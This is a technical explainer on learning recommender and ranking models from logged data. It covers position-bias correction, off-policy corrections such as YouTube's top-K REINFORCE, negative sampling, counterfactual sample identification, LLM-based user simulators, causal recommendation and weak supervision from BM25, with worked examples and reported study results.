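Suppose a list has three items with attraction probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and users look at the first, second and third positions 100%, 50% and 25% of the time. The position-based model predicts 0.70 clicks if the items are ranked from most to least attractive, and 0.475 if that order is reversed. The cascade model predicts a 72% chance of a click in any order, because the user keeps reading until something appeals. Both predictions rise with each item's attraction probability, so using cautious estimates of these probabilities gives a cautious estimate for the whole list. On four ranking datasets, policies chosen this way beat those trained with IPS.

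### Weighting features instead of items

Very large catalogues cause trouble even when the system shows one item at a time, because most items rarely appear in the log. One remedy is to weight by features that many items share. If e_i stands for the features of the item in row i, the estimator is

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ_i r_i · π(e_i|x_i) / π₀(e_i|x_i)

where π(e|x) is the total probability that π gives to items with features e. *Efficient Offline Learning of Ranking Policies via Top-k Policy Decomposition* (2026) cites several methods from this line of research, including one that uses *embeddings*, the lists of numbers with which neural networks describe items.

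Suppose a service has 1,000 films in 20 equal genres, and its logging policy picks films uniformly at random. The target policy always shows one particular horror film. In a log of 20,000 requests, IPS can use only the rows with that film, about 20 of them, each with a weight of 1,000. Weighting by genre uses about 1,000 horror rows, each with a weight of 20. Genre weighting would work even for a film that the logging policy never showed, since the support condition now applies to genres.

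The drawback is that the method estimates the average click rate for horror films rather than the rate for the chosen film. If users click the chosen film 20% of the time and horror films in general 10% of the time, the estimate will be 10%, however long the log is. The method is unbiased only if the features capture everything about an item that affects the response. More detailed features reduce the bias but increase the variance again, and once every item has unique features, the method is the same as plain IPS. A reward model can help by predicting how items within a group differ.

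### Correcting clicks for position

The weights above correct for what the policy chose to show. Position bias needs another kind of propensity, the chance that the user looked at the item. The *examination model* assumes that people click an item if they see it and find it relevant:

P(click on a at position k) = P(user sees position k) × P(a is relevant)

*Accelerated Convergence for Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Jagerman and de Rijke, 2020) describes the standard correction, which divides each click by the probability that the user saw its position. Suppose 20% of readers would find article A relevant and 40% would find B relevant. Everyone sees A in first place, and a quarter of readers see B in fifth. In 100 visits, A gets 20 clicks and B gets 10. Dividing by 1 and 0.25 gives 20 and 40, the right ratio. These weights depend on readers' attention, not on the policy's randomness, so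 they can also be used with fixed rankings.

A service can measure how much attention each rank gets by shuffling results, as Sowiport and JabRef did, or by finding documents that past A/B tests placed at different ranks. If the same document gets 12% of clicks at rank one and 6% at rank three, rank three gets about half as much attention as rank one. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) describes a third approach, dual learning, which trains a ranker and a model of attention together because the accuracy of each depends on the other. Attention also varies between people, so *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lets the viewing probabilities depend on the user.

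Large weights slow training as well as adding noise. Jagerman and de Rijke prove a bound on the training error proportional to M/√T, where M is the largest weight and T is the number of training steps. If the least visible position has a 1% chance of being seen, M is 100, and reaching the same bound takes 10,000 times as many steps as it would if every weight were 1. They propose picking clicks for training in proportion to their weights, instead of multiplying each update by a weight. This method remains unbiased and converged faster in their tests.

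### Learning attention and relevance together

A *two-tower model* learns both factors from the clicks themselves. (The same name is common for retrieval models with separate vectors for users and items, which do a different job.) One neural network scores the item's relevance from its content. The other scores the circumstances, such as the position and the type of device. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, analyse the usual form, which adds the two scores:

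P(click on a at position k) = σ(θ_k + γ_a), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here θ_k is the score for position k and γ_a is the score for item a. The live service ranks items by γ_a alone. YouTube, Airbnb and Yandex have used models of this kind.

Clicks reveal only the sum of the scores. Suppose A always appears first and gets clicks 50% of the time, while B always appears second and gets them 27% of the time. The sums are 0 and −1. B may be less relevant, or fewer people may look at second place, and both explanations fit the log equally well. If the service sometimes swaps A and B, the change in their click rates shows how much of the difference is due to position. The service doesn't need to swap items between every pair of positions, as long as shared items link all the positions in a chain. Similar items can also link positions if the model must give them similar scores. The more features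 the model uses, the fewer items count as similar.

A good logging policy might make the separation even harder, because it puts relevant items on top and so makes position a clue to relevance. Earlier studies had found that two-tower models got worse as the policy that collected their data got better, and some researchers blamed this *confounding* of position with relevance. Hager and colleagues prove that the logging policy does no harm if the log allows the scores to be separated and the model can match users' behaviour exactly. The harm arises when the model's errors are related to position, as happened in their simulations when the logging policy used 136 features and the new model had only 100 of them.

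The earlier simulations had a similar flaw, because they ranked the logged items by expert labels that the model's features could not fully predict. Weighting each row by the inverse of how often the policy put that item at that rank reduced the distortion. The weighting could not correct the model's underlying errors, or help with a log that had no variation in rank.

### What Baidu's search logs showed

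Simulated clicks usually follow the examination model, so tests that use them favor corrections based on that model. In 2022, the Chinese search company Baidu made a harder test possible by releasing 1.2 billion real search sessions and expert relevance ratings for about 400,000 query-document pairs. In tests by the dataset's creators, four corrections did no better overall than ignoring position bias. But the models in those tests also scored below a random ordering, which suggested a problem with the experiment.

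Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) cleaned the data and trained new models in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*. The table shows how well the models' rankings matched the expert ratings, measured by discounted gain over the top ten results. Higher is better, and a random order scores 6.69.

| What the training objective looks at | No correction | Clicks weighted by attention | Attention learned in training |
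|---|---|---|---|
| One document at a time | 7.55 | 7.44 | 7.64 (two-tower) |
| The whole list | 7.84 | 7.89 | 7.89 (dual learning) |
| Pairs of documents | 8.23 | – | 8.22 (pairwise debiasing) |

The choice of training objective mattered much more than the correction. The two-tower correction raised the score from 7.25 to 7.46, but weighting clicks in the whole-list version lowered it from 8.48 to 7.45. BM25, a decades-old formula that scores documents by matching words, reached 9.54 without learning from any clicks. Training a full language model on the clicks gave erratic results.

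These logs did contain position bias. Four ways of estimating it gave similar answers, and every correction that predicted clicks predicted them better than the uncorrected model. The expert ratings may be part of the explanation. Experts rated documents from the top 1,000 candidates, while users had clicked only on the top ten, and just 12.7% of the rated queries appeared in the training data. Oosterhuis (2020), in *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings*, also points out that experts and users often disagree about relevance, and that personalised recommendation may have no experts to consult. The Baidu results are therefore good evidence that correcting for position does not make clicks agree with expert judgement, but weaker evidence that it fails to find what users want to click.

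de Haan and Hager (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models*, tested whether confounding was to blame. They trained a model to reproduce Baidu's original ranking, and it scored 0.353 on the expert ratings (normalised this time), against 0.317 for a random order. The logging policy therefore did tend to put relevant documents on top. Yet the ordinary two-tower model scored 0.375, slightly above the 0.366 of a model with no correction, and two proposed remedies for confounding lowered its score to 0.369 and 0.366. It did not do worse on queries that the logging policy had ranked well, as the confounding theory predicts. A model trained on expert ratings reached 0.539. Since the reproduced policy was only a little better than random, this was a mild test, and confounding could still matter on a service with a stronger ranker.

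Later results are more favourable. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) also uses Baidu's data. Its method first models how items got their positions, then adds the part that model doesn't explain to the model that predicts clicks. According to *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (2026), a summary by one of the method's developers, it beat existing corrections on benchmark and industrial data. *Isotonic Layer* (2026) reports a test on live traffic in which a two-tower design produced significant gains, while hiding the position from the model in 15% of training examples, a common shortcut, had no significant effect on any main measure. Live tests like this avoid the disagreement between users and experts.

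### YouTube's correction for a page of videos

YouTube has to fill a page from a catalogue of millions of videos. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) describe how they trained one of YouTube's retrieval models to do this. The model gives each video a probability, and the REINFORCE algorithm raises the probability of each logged video in proportion to the reward that followed.

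Without a correction, the algorithm favors some items partly because the old logging policy showed them often. In the first simulation, ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the logging policy shows the worst item most often and the best least often. The uncorrected policy learns to show each item with probability proportional to its reward times its logging probability, so it shows items 5 and 6 most, at 13.6% each, and the best item only 4.5% of the time. Multiplying each update by the importance weight leads the policy to favor the best item instead.

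The real propensities were unavailable because the logs came from several recommenders, some of which had no randomness. The engineers trained a second model to predict which video this mix of recommenders would show, and capped the importance weights at about 20. They ignored how the policies would differ later in the session. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* instead multiplies the weights over several steps.

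This standard correction still trains the policy to pick one best video, when the page has room for many. Chen and colleagues assume that the user interacts with at most one video on the page, and that a video's reward doesn't depend on the others. If the system draws K times from π and removes duplicates, video a appears on the page with probability

α(a|x) = 1 − (1 − π(a|x))^K

Training now maximises reward using α instead of π. By the chain rule, this multiplies each update by K(1 − π)^(K−1), which for K = 16 works out as follows:

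| Probability per draw | Chance of being on the page | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 15.8 |
| 10% | 81% | 3.3 |
| 30% | 99.7% | 0.08 |

The top-K correction strongly raises the probability of good videos that rarely appear. Once a video is almost certain to be on the page, the correction stops raising its probability, so others can gain. In a simulation with two good items, worth 10 and 9, and eight items worth 1, the standard correction put nearly all the probability on the item worth 10. The top-K version with K = 2 split it roughly 60 to 40 between the two good items, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

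On the live site, adding the standard correction nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the old model's top-ranked videos. The effects on users were smaller:

| Change tested | Time spent watching | Videos watched |
|---|---|---|
| Standard correction, compared with none | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction, compared with standard | +0.85% | −0.16% |

A later test that set K back to 1 cut watch time by 0.66%, which supports the main result. Raising the cap on the weights from about 20 to about 148 cut watch time by 0.52%, so controlling variance mattered almost as much as the top-K formula. According to the survey, these effects should not be added together, because each successful change became the baseline for the next test. Chen and colleagues took the rise in videos watched as a sign that people were enjoying the service more, but the top-K correction slightly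 lowered the number watched, which by the same reasoning suggests slightly less enjoyment.

### When retrieval never finds the item

The YouTube model was one of several *candidate generators*, the models that handle the retrieval stage. Splitting retrieval from ranking creates its own support problem, because if the old generator never retrieved an item, the ranker could not show it, however random the ranker was.

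*CASP* (Chapagain, 2026) studies how to use old logs to choose between combinations of generator and ranker. Judging the generator by a retrieval score alone can lead to a very poor choice, because the generator's value depends on what the ranker does with the candidates. In a small constructed example, selecting by retrieval score led to a system with a value of 0.21, when the best had a value of 0.85.

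CASP, short for Coupled Action-Set Pessimism, judges both stages together. The importance weight w is the target system's probability of choosing that generator and then that item, divided by the logging system's probability of doing the same. Chapagain defines the *support burden* B(π) as the average of w² over the logging system's choices, and shows that it limits the variance of IPS. For the earlier policy that shows item B 80% of the time, the burden is 3.25 if the logging policy showed B 20% of the time, and 64 if it showed B 1% of the time. CASP selects the system with the highest

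V̂_DR(π) − λ · B̂(π)

where V̂_DR is the doubly robust estimate, B̂ is the estimated burden and λ sets how much caution to apply. Across four sets of simulations, its choices were worth 1% less on average than those of the best competing method, but had a 31% lower burden.

A second experiment used film ratings from MovieLens with four generators and an invented logging policy. Selecting by estimated value alone favoured a system with an estimate of 0.888, but about 65% of that system's choices were combinations that the logging policy could never have produced. CASP selected a system with an estimate of 0.831 and almost no such choices. Two common diagnostics did not reveal the problem. The largest weight in the log was nearly the same for both systems, and the effective sample size, which measures how many rows effectively contribute to an estimate, was better for the system with more unsupported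 choices. Both diagnostics use only the rows in the log, so they cannot detect choices that have no rows there.

The experiment doesn't show that the rejected system would have been worse for real users, because MovieLens has no record of what a live recommender showed. CASP also covers only systems that end by picking a single item, so it does not yet handle the lists most services display. A service using it also needs to know which items each generator could have proposed. Kuaishou's *RecFlow* is one of the few logs that record even part of this information.

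## How are unseen alternatives turned into training examples?

Many recommenders learn without importance weights, from data that pair each item the user clicked with a second item. The model learns to score the clicked item higher. Without the second item, the data would contain only clicks, and a model could fit them perfectly by predicting a click for everything. Engineers have to choose the second item, usually without knowing how the user would have responded to it.

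### Pairing a click with another item

The usual objective is Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), which *Towards Reliable Negative Sampling for Recommendation with Implicit Feedback via In-Community Popularity* (2026) sets out. Each training example consists of a user u, an item i that the user clicked, and a *negative* j, an item with no recorded click. If s_ui and s_uj are the model's scores for the two items, training minimises

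−ln σ(s_ui − s_uj)

where σ is the function from the two-tower model that turns any number into a probability. The size of each update is proportional to 1 − σ(s_ui − s_uj). If the clicked item already leads by five points, the update is 0.7% of its maximum size. If the clicked item trails by one point, the figure is 73%.

A video drawn at random from a huge catalogue usually doesn't interest the user, so the model already scores it far below the clicked one and learns almost nothing from the pair. *Hard negatives* are unseen items that the current model scores highly. A common way to find one is to draw several unseen items at random and keep the one with the highest score.

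*Direct preference optimisation*, a method from language-model training, applies the same loss to a pair of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It replaces each score with β · ln(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)), which measures how far training has raised the answer's probability above that in a frozen reference model. For language models, a person or another model has normally compared the two answers. Pairs built from click logs seldom come from such a comparison, because the "rejected" item is typically one the user skipped or never saw.

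A *false negative* is an item that the training data label as bad although the user would have liked it. Each kind of alternative produces them in its own way:

| Alternative | Assumption | How a good item gets a bad label |
|---|---|---|
| Random unseen item | the user would probably not want it | the draw happens to hit something the user would like |
| Item shown but not clicked | the user saw it and turned it down | the user never looked that far, or had time for only one item |
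| Hard negative | the model's high score is a mistake | the model's high score is correct |
| Preference pair | the user prefers the clicked item | the user never compared the two |

### Harder negatives contain more mistakes

A good recommender gives high scores to items the user would like, so choosing high-scoring unseen items as negatives will produce many false negatives. *Simplify and Robustify Negative Sampling for Implicit Collaborative Filtering* (Ding, Quan and colleagues, 2020) confirmed on film ratings that the harder the selected negatives were, the larger the share that were false. It also found that the scores of false negatives stayed high throughout training, while those of other hard negatives fluctuated more. Its method therefore selects unseen items with high but unstable scores as negatives.

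In *Evidence Before Sampling*, Rajpal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured how often sampled negatives are actually positives, using KuaiRec, where nearly every response is known. They thinned the data until about 5% of responses were positive, then hid three quarters of the positive responses in the training set. Among the selected negatives with a known answer, 4.7% of random ones were false, compared with 6.9% of hard ones and 9.9% of the hardest 5%. These mistakes also cause large updates, because the BPR loss produces larger gradients for negatives with high scores.

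The model trained on hard negatives was worse overall at separating liked from disliked videos than the one trained on random negatives (0.080 against 0.094 on a measure that combines precision and recall). But users liked its top recommendation 33% of the time, against 24% for the other model.

Another approach uses each item's record to estimate how likely it is to be a true negative. Missing data can distort this estimate too, since hiding an item's positive responses makes the item look worse. Rajpal and colleagues instead look for simple rules about which groups of users respond badly to which groups of items, and draw negatives from those groups. This cut the share of false negatives to 3.2% and raised the overall score to 0.134. But when no positive responses were hidden, random sampling scored 0.153 and the rules scored 0.109. Cleaner negatives do not always make a better recommender,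 because filtering can remove informative examples along with mislabeled ones.

Items that the user saw and did not click seem safer as negatives. In the news dataset MIND, which records the articles on each reader's screen, Rajpal and colleagues found that at least 98.5% of the selected negatives with a known outcome had in fact not been clicked. Choosing at random would do about as well, because readers clicked only about 1.5% of the candidates with known outcomes.

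### Counterfactual Sample Identification

*Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification* (Gilotte, Aouali and colleagues, 2025) uses unseen alternatives without guessing whether the user would have liked them. At Criteo, the online advertising company where the researchers work, the chance of a click can vary a hundredfold with the user and the website, while replacing an average recommendation with a good one typically changes it by less than a factor of two. A reward model for the direct method therefore has to learn mostly about contexts, and can confuse the effect of an item with the effect of the situations in which the old policy showed it.

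Counterfactual Sample Identification (CSI) discards every logged row without a click. For each remaining row, it draws a second item from the logging policy's probabilities in the same context. It labels the clicked item 1 and the drawn item 0. An ordinary classifier then learns to predict the label from the context and the item.

Take the earlier log of 1,000 impressions, in which A got 80 clicks from 800 showings and B got 40 from 200. CSI keeps the 120 clicked rows and draws 120 alternatives, about 80% of them A:

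| Item | Clicked (label 1) | Drawn from the logging policy (label 0) | Share with label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 96 | 45% |
| B | 40 | 24 | 63% |

The classifier scores B higher than A, and B does have the higher click rate. A appears more often than B among the clicks, but it outnumbers B by an even larger ratio among the draws.

The general proof follows the same steps. Let r(x, a) be the probability of a click on item a in context x, and r̄(x) the average click probability in that context under the logging policy. By Bayes' rule, item a makes up a share π₀(a|x) · r(x, a)/r̄(x) of the clicked rows in that context. It makes up a share π₀(a|x) of the draws. The two groups are the same size, so the probability that a row with item a has the label 1 is

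f(x, a) = [π₀(a|x) · r(x, a)/r̄(x)] / [π₀(a|x) · r(x, a)/r̄(x) + π₀(a|x)] = r(x, a) / (r(x, a) + r̄(x))

The propensity cancels, and r̄(x) is the same for every item within one context, so ranking items by f also ranks them by expected reward. An output above 0.5 means that the item's expected reward is higher than the logging policy's average. If every item is a hundred times less likely to get a click on one website than on another, the outputs are the same on both, so the classifier doesn't have to learn each website's overall click rate.

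The proof depends on drawing the alternatives from the logging policy. If the 120 alternatives were half A and half B, as with random negatives, A would be labeled 1 in 80 of its 140 rows (57%) and B in 40 of its 100 (40%). The classifier would score A higher, even though it is the worse item, because the old policy showed it more often.

The label 0 indicates only where the item came from, so CSI has no false negatives in the usual sense. If the draw picks the clicked item again, the two rows cancel out. This always happens when the logging policy is deterministic, and the classifier can then only learn to output 0.5. CSI therefore needs support and known propensities, as IPS does. It also handles only binary rewards, such as click or no click.

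A single draw adds noise, which engineers can remove by including every available item with label 0 and weighting it by its propensity. Gilotte and colleagues compared both versions with the direct method and a recent IPS method in simulations with 128 contexts and 32 items. A score of 1 is the best possible policy and 0 the worst:

| Method | 10,000 rows | 100,000 rows | 500,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
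| Direct method | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| CSI, one draw | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| CSI, all items weighted | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| IPS | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

IPS performed best at every log size, and the direct method beat CSI on the smallest log. CSI did better in Criteo's live system, where it set the size of the product grid in banner advertisements and increased clicks over the existing direct method, using the same features and type of model. IPS had predicted a 1.5% gain, but the paper's text reports 0.5% to 1% and its results table shows 0.4% to 0.5%.

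Two further tests support the method. When each model could learn only from its own quarter of the users, CSI got about 0.5% more clicks than the direct method. When both used fewer features for privacy reasons, the direct method lost 5% to 8% of clicks relative to the full system, while CSI lost 1% to 2%. CSI's smaller loss suggests that most of the direct method's loss came from confusing the effects of context and item, not from the missing information.

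The engineers also trained a model directly on the IPS objective. Its IPS estimate on held-out data was clearly better than the live system's, but its live results did not match the estimate. They suspect that one banner slightly affects how the user responds to later ones, an effect the estimator ignores. They could not explain why this would hurt IPS more than CSI. Although testing on held-out data guards against memorising the log, it cannot reveal a wrong assumption that training and evaluation share.

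### Scores from a stronger model

Another way to fill in a missing response is to use a larger model's prediction. This is *distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" that takes too much computation to run for every request. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) uses it at the streaming service Yandex Music to train on tracks that were not on the user's screen.

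For each logged request, the model being trained proposes tracks, just as it would for a live user. The teacher scores them using up to 8,000 events from the user's history, and the student learns to minimise the average absolute difference between its scores and the teacher's. The teacher also scores the tracks that the old system displayed. More than 90% of the distinct tracks it scores come from the model's own proposals. The tests below compare the two sources:

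| Tracks scored in training | Overlap with the teacher's top ten | Logged pairs in the right order (weighted) |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 56.5% | 58.9% |
| Model's proposals only | 56.2% | 57.3% |
| Displayed tracks only | 29.8% | 58.7% |

A student trained only on displayed tracks is nearly as good at ordering displayed tracks, but agrees with the teacher much less on the tracks it would propose. Teacher scores fix this mismatch, but they are predictions from a model trained on logs, as in the direct method. The teacher orders 62% of the logged pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. No comparable test exists for tracks without a logged response.

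In a live test, the new model replaced a system with more than 15 candidate generators and separate ranking stages. Listening time rose by 1.6%, likes rose by 7.1%, and the share of unfinished tracks fell by 9.7%. The test changed the whole system at once, so it does not show how much the teacher's scores contributed. Lipkina and colleagues did not measure whether listening became concentrated on fewer artists, a possible sign of the popularity loop.

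In *Bridging the Gap*, Khani, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn that a student model learns its teacher's biases as well as its knowledge. They tested this on Google's video recommenders, using noisy predictions of a user's long-term value to the platform. A student with one output for both real outcomes and teacher scores had an error of 12.20, almost the same as a model with no teacher (12.21). Giving the teacher's scores a separate output reduced the error to 12.15.

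### Invented histories and simulated users

*Counterfactual data augmentation* edits a logged history and uses a model to predict what would have followed. For example, an engineer might replace one film in a sequence, then add the edited sequence and the predicted next choice to the training data. *AlignUSER* (2026) applies this idea to shopping sessions. One model predicts which page would have appeared if the shopper had acted differently, and another learns from comparing these alternatives with what the shopper did.

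Other methods generate whole histories. *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) builds a graph from logs and creates histories by random walks through it, which removes the effects of position and display order. Standard models trained only on these histories ranked items better than models trained on the real logs. *Synthetic Data from Cross-Domain Events for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) converts a user's actions in one domain into training events for another. Both methods rearrange evidence the service already has. This can reduce noise and bias, but it doesn't show how anyone would respond to an item that no user has seen.

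*User simulators* go further by inventing the response. *Mirroring Users* (2025) defines a simulator as a model that takes a user's profile and history and a displayed list, and estimates the probability that the user will choose each item. Most recent simulators are language models that imitate a particular user. In *More Than a Score* (2026), the recommender proposes items and a simulator writes the user's supposed opinion of them, which the recommender uses to improve its proposals. A simulator can respond to any item any number of times, so it appears to solve the missing-data problem completely, provided that its responses match those of real people.

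### Do simulated users respond like real ones?

In the strictest test, a simulator must predict a real person's next action. *AlignUSER* reports that GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from 2025, predicted the exact next click or search in real shopping sessions 21.5% of the time. Removing the description of the shopper made no real difference (22.1%). A simulator trained on human sessions reached 52.9%, and its purchase rate was within about two percentage points of the human rate. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) points out that exact prediction is a harsh standard, since two different searches can express the same intention. The study also found that agents can look convincingly human while predicting individual steps poorly.

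Average behaviour matters more than individual clicks when choosing between recommenders. *AlignUSER* and *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) both simulated 55 past A/B tests on a food recommendation platform, and their results correlated better with the real outcomes than those of earlier simulators. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* also used its simulator to choose a recommender's settings. After deployment, average satisfaction was 4.24, compared with 3.82 for the original settings and 3.86 for settings chosen by NDCG. This is the most direct evidence that simulated users can improve a real recommender, although the study gives no margins of error for these gains.

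*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) shows how easily such results can mislead. The study simulated 67 past marketing tests at a large online retailer, using 1,000 agents per test, each modelled on a real customer. The simulator correctly predicted whether the change helped or hurt in 70% of tests. Always predicting "helped" would have been right in 57%, and because most effects were small and noisy, repeating the real experiment would have agreed with the first result in only 69%. The simulator also tended to predict positive effects, so some of its accuracy may come from that bias rather than from information about each test.

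The simulator's predicted effects were far too large. Hut and Masoero corrected them by comparing simulated with real behaviour before each test began, which reduced the squared error about 77-fold on 16 tests. Shrinking every prediction towards zero would also reduce the error when real effects are small, so the reduction doesn't show that the simulator can pick the better option. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) found the opposite error on tests from the Upworthy archive, where uncorrected language-model responses recovered only 39% of the human effect. Calibration against human responses removed this underestimate, but it requires data from real people.

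Simulated users are also too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found them more polite and cooperative than real people in customer-service tasks. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) describes simulators that accept too many recommendations and favour popular items. Some can see the item they are supposed to be looking for, which makes a recommender's success meaningless.

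Simulated users overstate interest most when the real person is not interested. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) took 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, and used a simulator to write the customer's next message at several points. A second model rated each real and simulated message on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy. The simulator overstated the interest of eventual buyers by 0.09 steps and that of non-buyers by 0.40. Real non-buyers were resisting in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated non-buyers. Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient made it less enthusiastic on average, but mostly because the simulated buyers became too reluctant.

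These were sales chats, and a simulator trained on viewing logs might do better. But a recommender needs simulated responses mainly to learn which unseen items a user would reject, and language-model simulators have been least accurate at predicting rejection. Their responses are safer for screening ideas before a live test than for replacing real negative examples.

### What would the user have done anyway?

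All the methods so far concern how a user would respond to a different recommendation. A shop may also want to know what the customer would have done with no recommendation. Suppose a customer buys bread on 80% of visits when the shop recommends it and on 78% when it doesn't. For a new sauce, the figures are 20% and 3%. A recommender that picks the product most likely to be bought will recommend the bread, even though this adds only two sales per hundred recommendations and recommending the sauce would add 17.

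*Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (Sato, Takemori and colleagues, 2020) trains a recommender to rank items by how much a recommendation raises the probability of purchase. No log shows the same visit both with and without the recommendation, so the method estimates this difference using the propensity P, the probability that the shop recommends the item. A purchase counts as 1/P if the item was recommended and −1/(1 − P) if it was not. If a shop recommends a sauce on 10% of visits, and customers buy it on 20% of those visits and 3% of the others, the two kinds of purchase count as 10 and −1.11. The average per visit is 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.03 × 1.11 = 0.17, which is the correct effect.

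Training modifies the BPR loss so that unprompted purchases count against an item, whereas ordinary BPR counts them in its favour. When a customer bought an item after it was recommended, the model learns to score it above a randomly chosen item, with a weight of 1/P. When the customer bought it unprompted, the model learns to score it below the random item, with a weight of 1/(1 − P). Items that people regularly buy on their own therefore move down the list. Clipping limits the largest weights.

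Sato and colleagues tested the method in simulations based on 93 weeks of purchases at a retailer, treating products in the weekly mailer as recommended. Ten recommendations from ordinary BPR produced 0.43 extra purchases per customer, while ten from the causal method produced 0.90. A version that used the same kind of weighting but learned only from purchases after a recommendation reached 0.87, so subtracting purchases that would have happened anyway accounted for little of the improvement. When the simulated recommendations followed customers' tastes more closely, the two versions were almost equal, at 0.73 and 0.72. The tests used the true effects of recommendations to tune each method, which a real shop could not do.

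A causal recommender can look worse on a standard dashboard. It avoids items that customers would have bought anyway, so purchases of recommended items may fall while total sales rise. An A/B test therefore has to count all purchases, including those that customers reach by searching. For advertisements and automatic video feeds, the causal effect is nearly the same as the ordinary reward, because people rarely come across the item any other way and the outcome without a recommendation is close to zero.

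## What can a model learn from a ranking made by hand-written rules?

A new service has no clicks to reweight or to pair with unseen items, so its engineers can begin with a *rule-based ranking*, which orders items by a hand-written formula such as "newest first". To train a model later, they can use this ranking as labels, learn from clicks on the lists it produced, or write rules to select which clicks to train on.

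### A formula as the teacher

BM25, the word-matching formula that did so well on Baidu's search data, gives a document this score, with its usual settings:

score = Σ_t idf(t) · 2.2 · f / (f + 1.2 · (0.25 + 0.75 · L))

The sum runs over the words t in the query. Here f is the number of times t appears in the document, L is the document's length divided by the average length, and idf(t) is larger for rarer words. In a document of average length, one occurrence of a word adds 1 × idf, two add 1.375 × idf in total, and ten add 1.96 × idf in total. For the query "car", an article about automobiles that never uses the word scores zero.

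In *Neural Ranking Models with Weak Supervision*, Dehghani, Zamani and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on BM25's output, with no clicks or human labels. This is a form of *weak supervision*, which means training on labels from an imperfect automatic source. They took 6.15 million queries from AOL's search logs and used BM25 to rank up to 1,000 news articles for each. The trained networks then re-ordered BM25's top 2,000 articles for each of 250 test queries with human relevance judgements.

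The table shows *mean average precision*, a score averaged over queries. For each relevant article, the calculation finds the share of results from the top of the ranking down to that article that are relevant. The query's score is the average of those shares. If the only two relevant articles are at ranks 1 and 4, the shares are 1 and 0.5, and the score is 0.75. BM25 itself scored 0.250.

| What the network learned to predict | Given BM25's own inputs | Given word counts | Given word vectors it learned itself |
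|---|---|---|---|
| BM25's score | 0.196 | 0.214 | 0.242 |
| Which of two articles BM25 puts first | 0.194 | 0.221 | 0.281 |
| The probability that one article comes first | 0.219 | 0.225 | 0.284 |

Only two of the nine networks beat BM25, the hand-written formula whose rankings they were trained on. The better one beat it by 13%, and the same design beat it by 36% on a collection of 50 million web pages.

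The networks in the first column had all the information they needed to reproduce the BM25 formula, yet did worse than it. Their error fell almost to zero on the training queries but not on held-out ones, so they had memorised BM25's choices without learning a general rule. Unlike BM25, a network with word vectors can treat related words as similar. Articles that BM25 ranks highly for "car" often mention engines and automobiles too, so over millions of queries the network can learn that these words are related.

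Some of the teacher's errors also cancel out. Suppose the rule puts a pair in the wrong order with probability ρ, whatever the pair. Call a loss *symmetric* if its values for the two possible labels always add up to a constant c. If L is the loss on the correct label, the expected loss on the rule's label is

(1 − ρ) · L + ρ · (c − L) = (1 − 2ρ) · L + ρ · c

If ρ is below a half, the model that minimises this also minimises L, so with enough data the wrong labels do no harm. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Weak Supervision for Information Retrieval* (Zamani and Croft, 2018) reports a general version of this result for ranked lists. The loss in the table's second row meets the condition whenever the two articles' scores differ by at most 1.

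### Errors the student inherits

A formula usually makes more mistakes on some kinds of pairs than on others, and for such uneven errors Zamani and Croft can only put an upper limit on the expected loss. If BM25 misorders some recognisable kind of pair more than half the time, a network that fits its labels well will learn the wrong order for those pairs, and training on more queries will reinforce the error. BM25 also has no information about whether an article is accurate or out of date, so its rankings can't teach a network to prefer accurate or recent articles. In this design, the network also can't recover an article that BM25 left out of the top 2,000.

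In *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval*, Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues (2021) trained a network to copy BM25, using 37 million sentences from Wikipedia as queries, and chose its settings by how well it agreed with BM25. On five sets of questions, the network found a passage containing the answer in its top 20 results 69.1% of the time on average, against 70.7% for BM25. It also reproduced BM25's weakness on one of these sets, Google's Natural Questions, where it scored 62.0% and BM25 scored 62.9%, while a network trained on questions with known answers scored 79.5%.

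A model trained on the output of several rule-based rankers can avoid some of the mistakes of any one of them. *Learning More From Less* (2019) found that an ordinary model trained on a rule-based ranker's output soon began to overfit. The paper's "noise-aware" model uses several rankers and estimates how reliable each label is. For the query "town of davie post office", one ranker had put one document above another, but the method gave that order a confidence of only about 50%. The noise-aware model beat the rule-based baseline. Combining rankers helps only where they make different mistakes, and formulas that all count matching words will share many of them.

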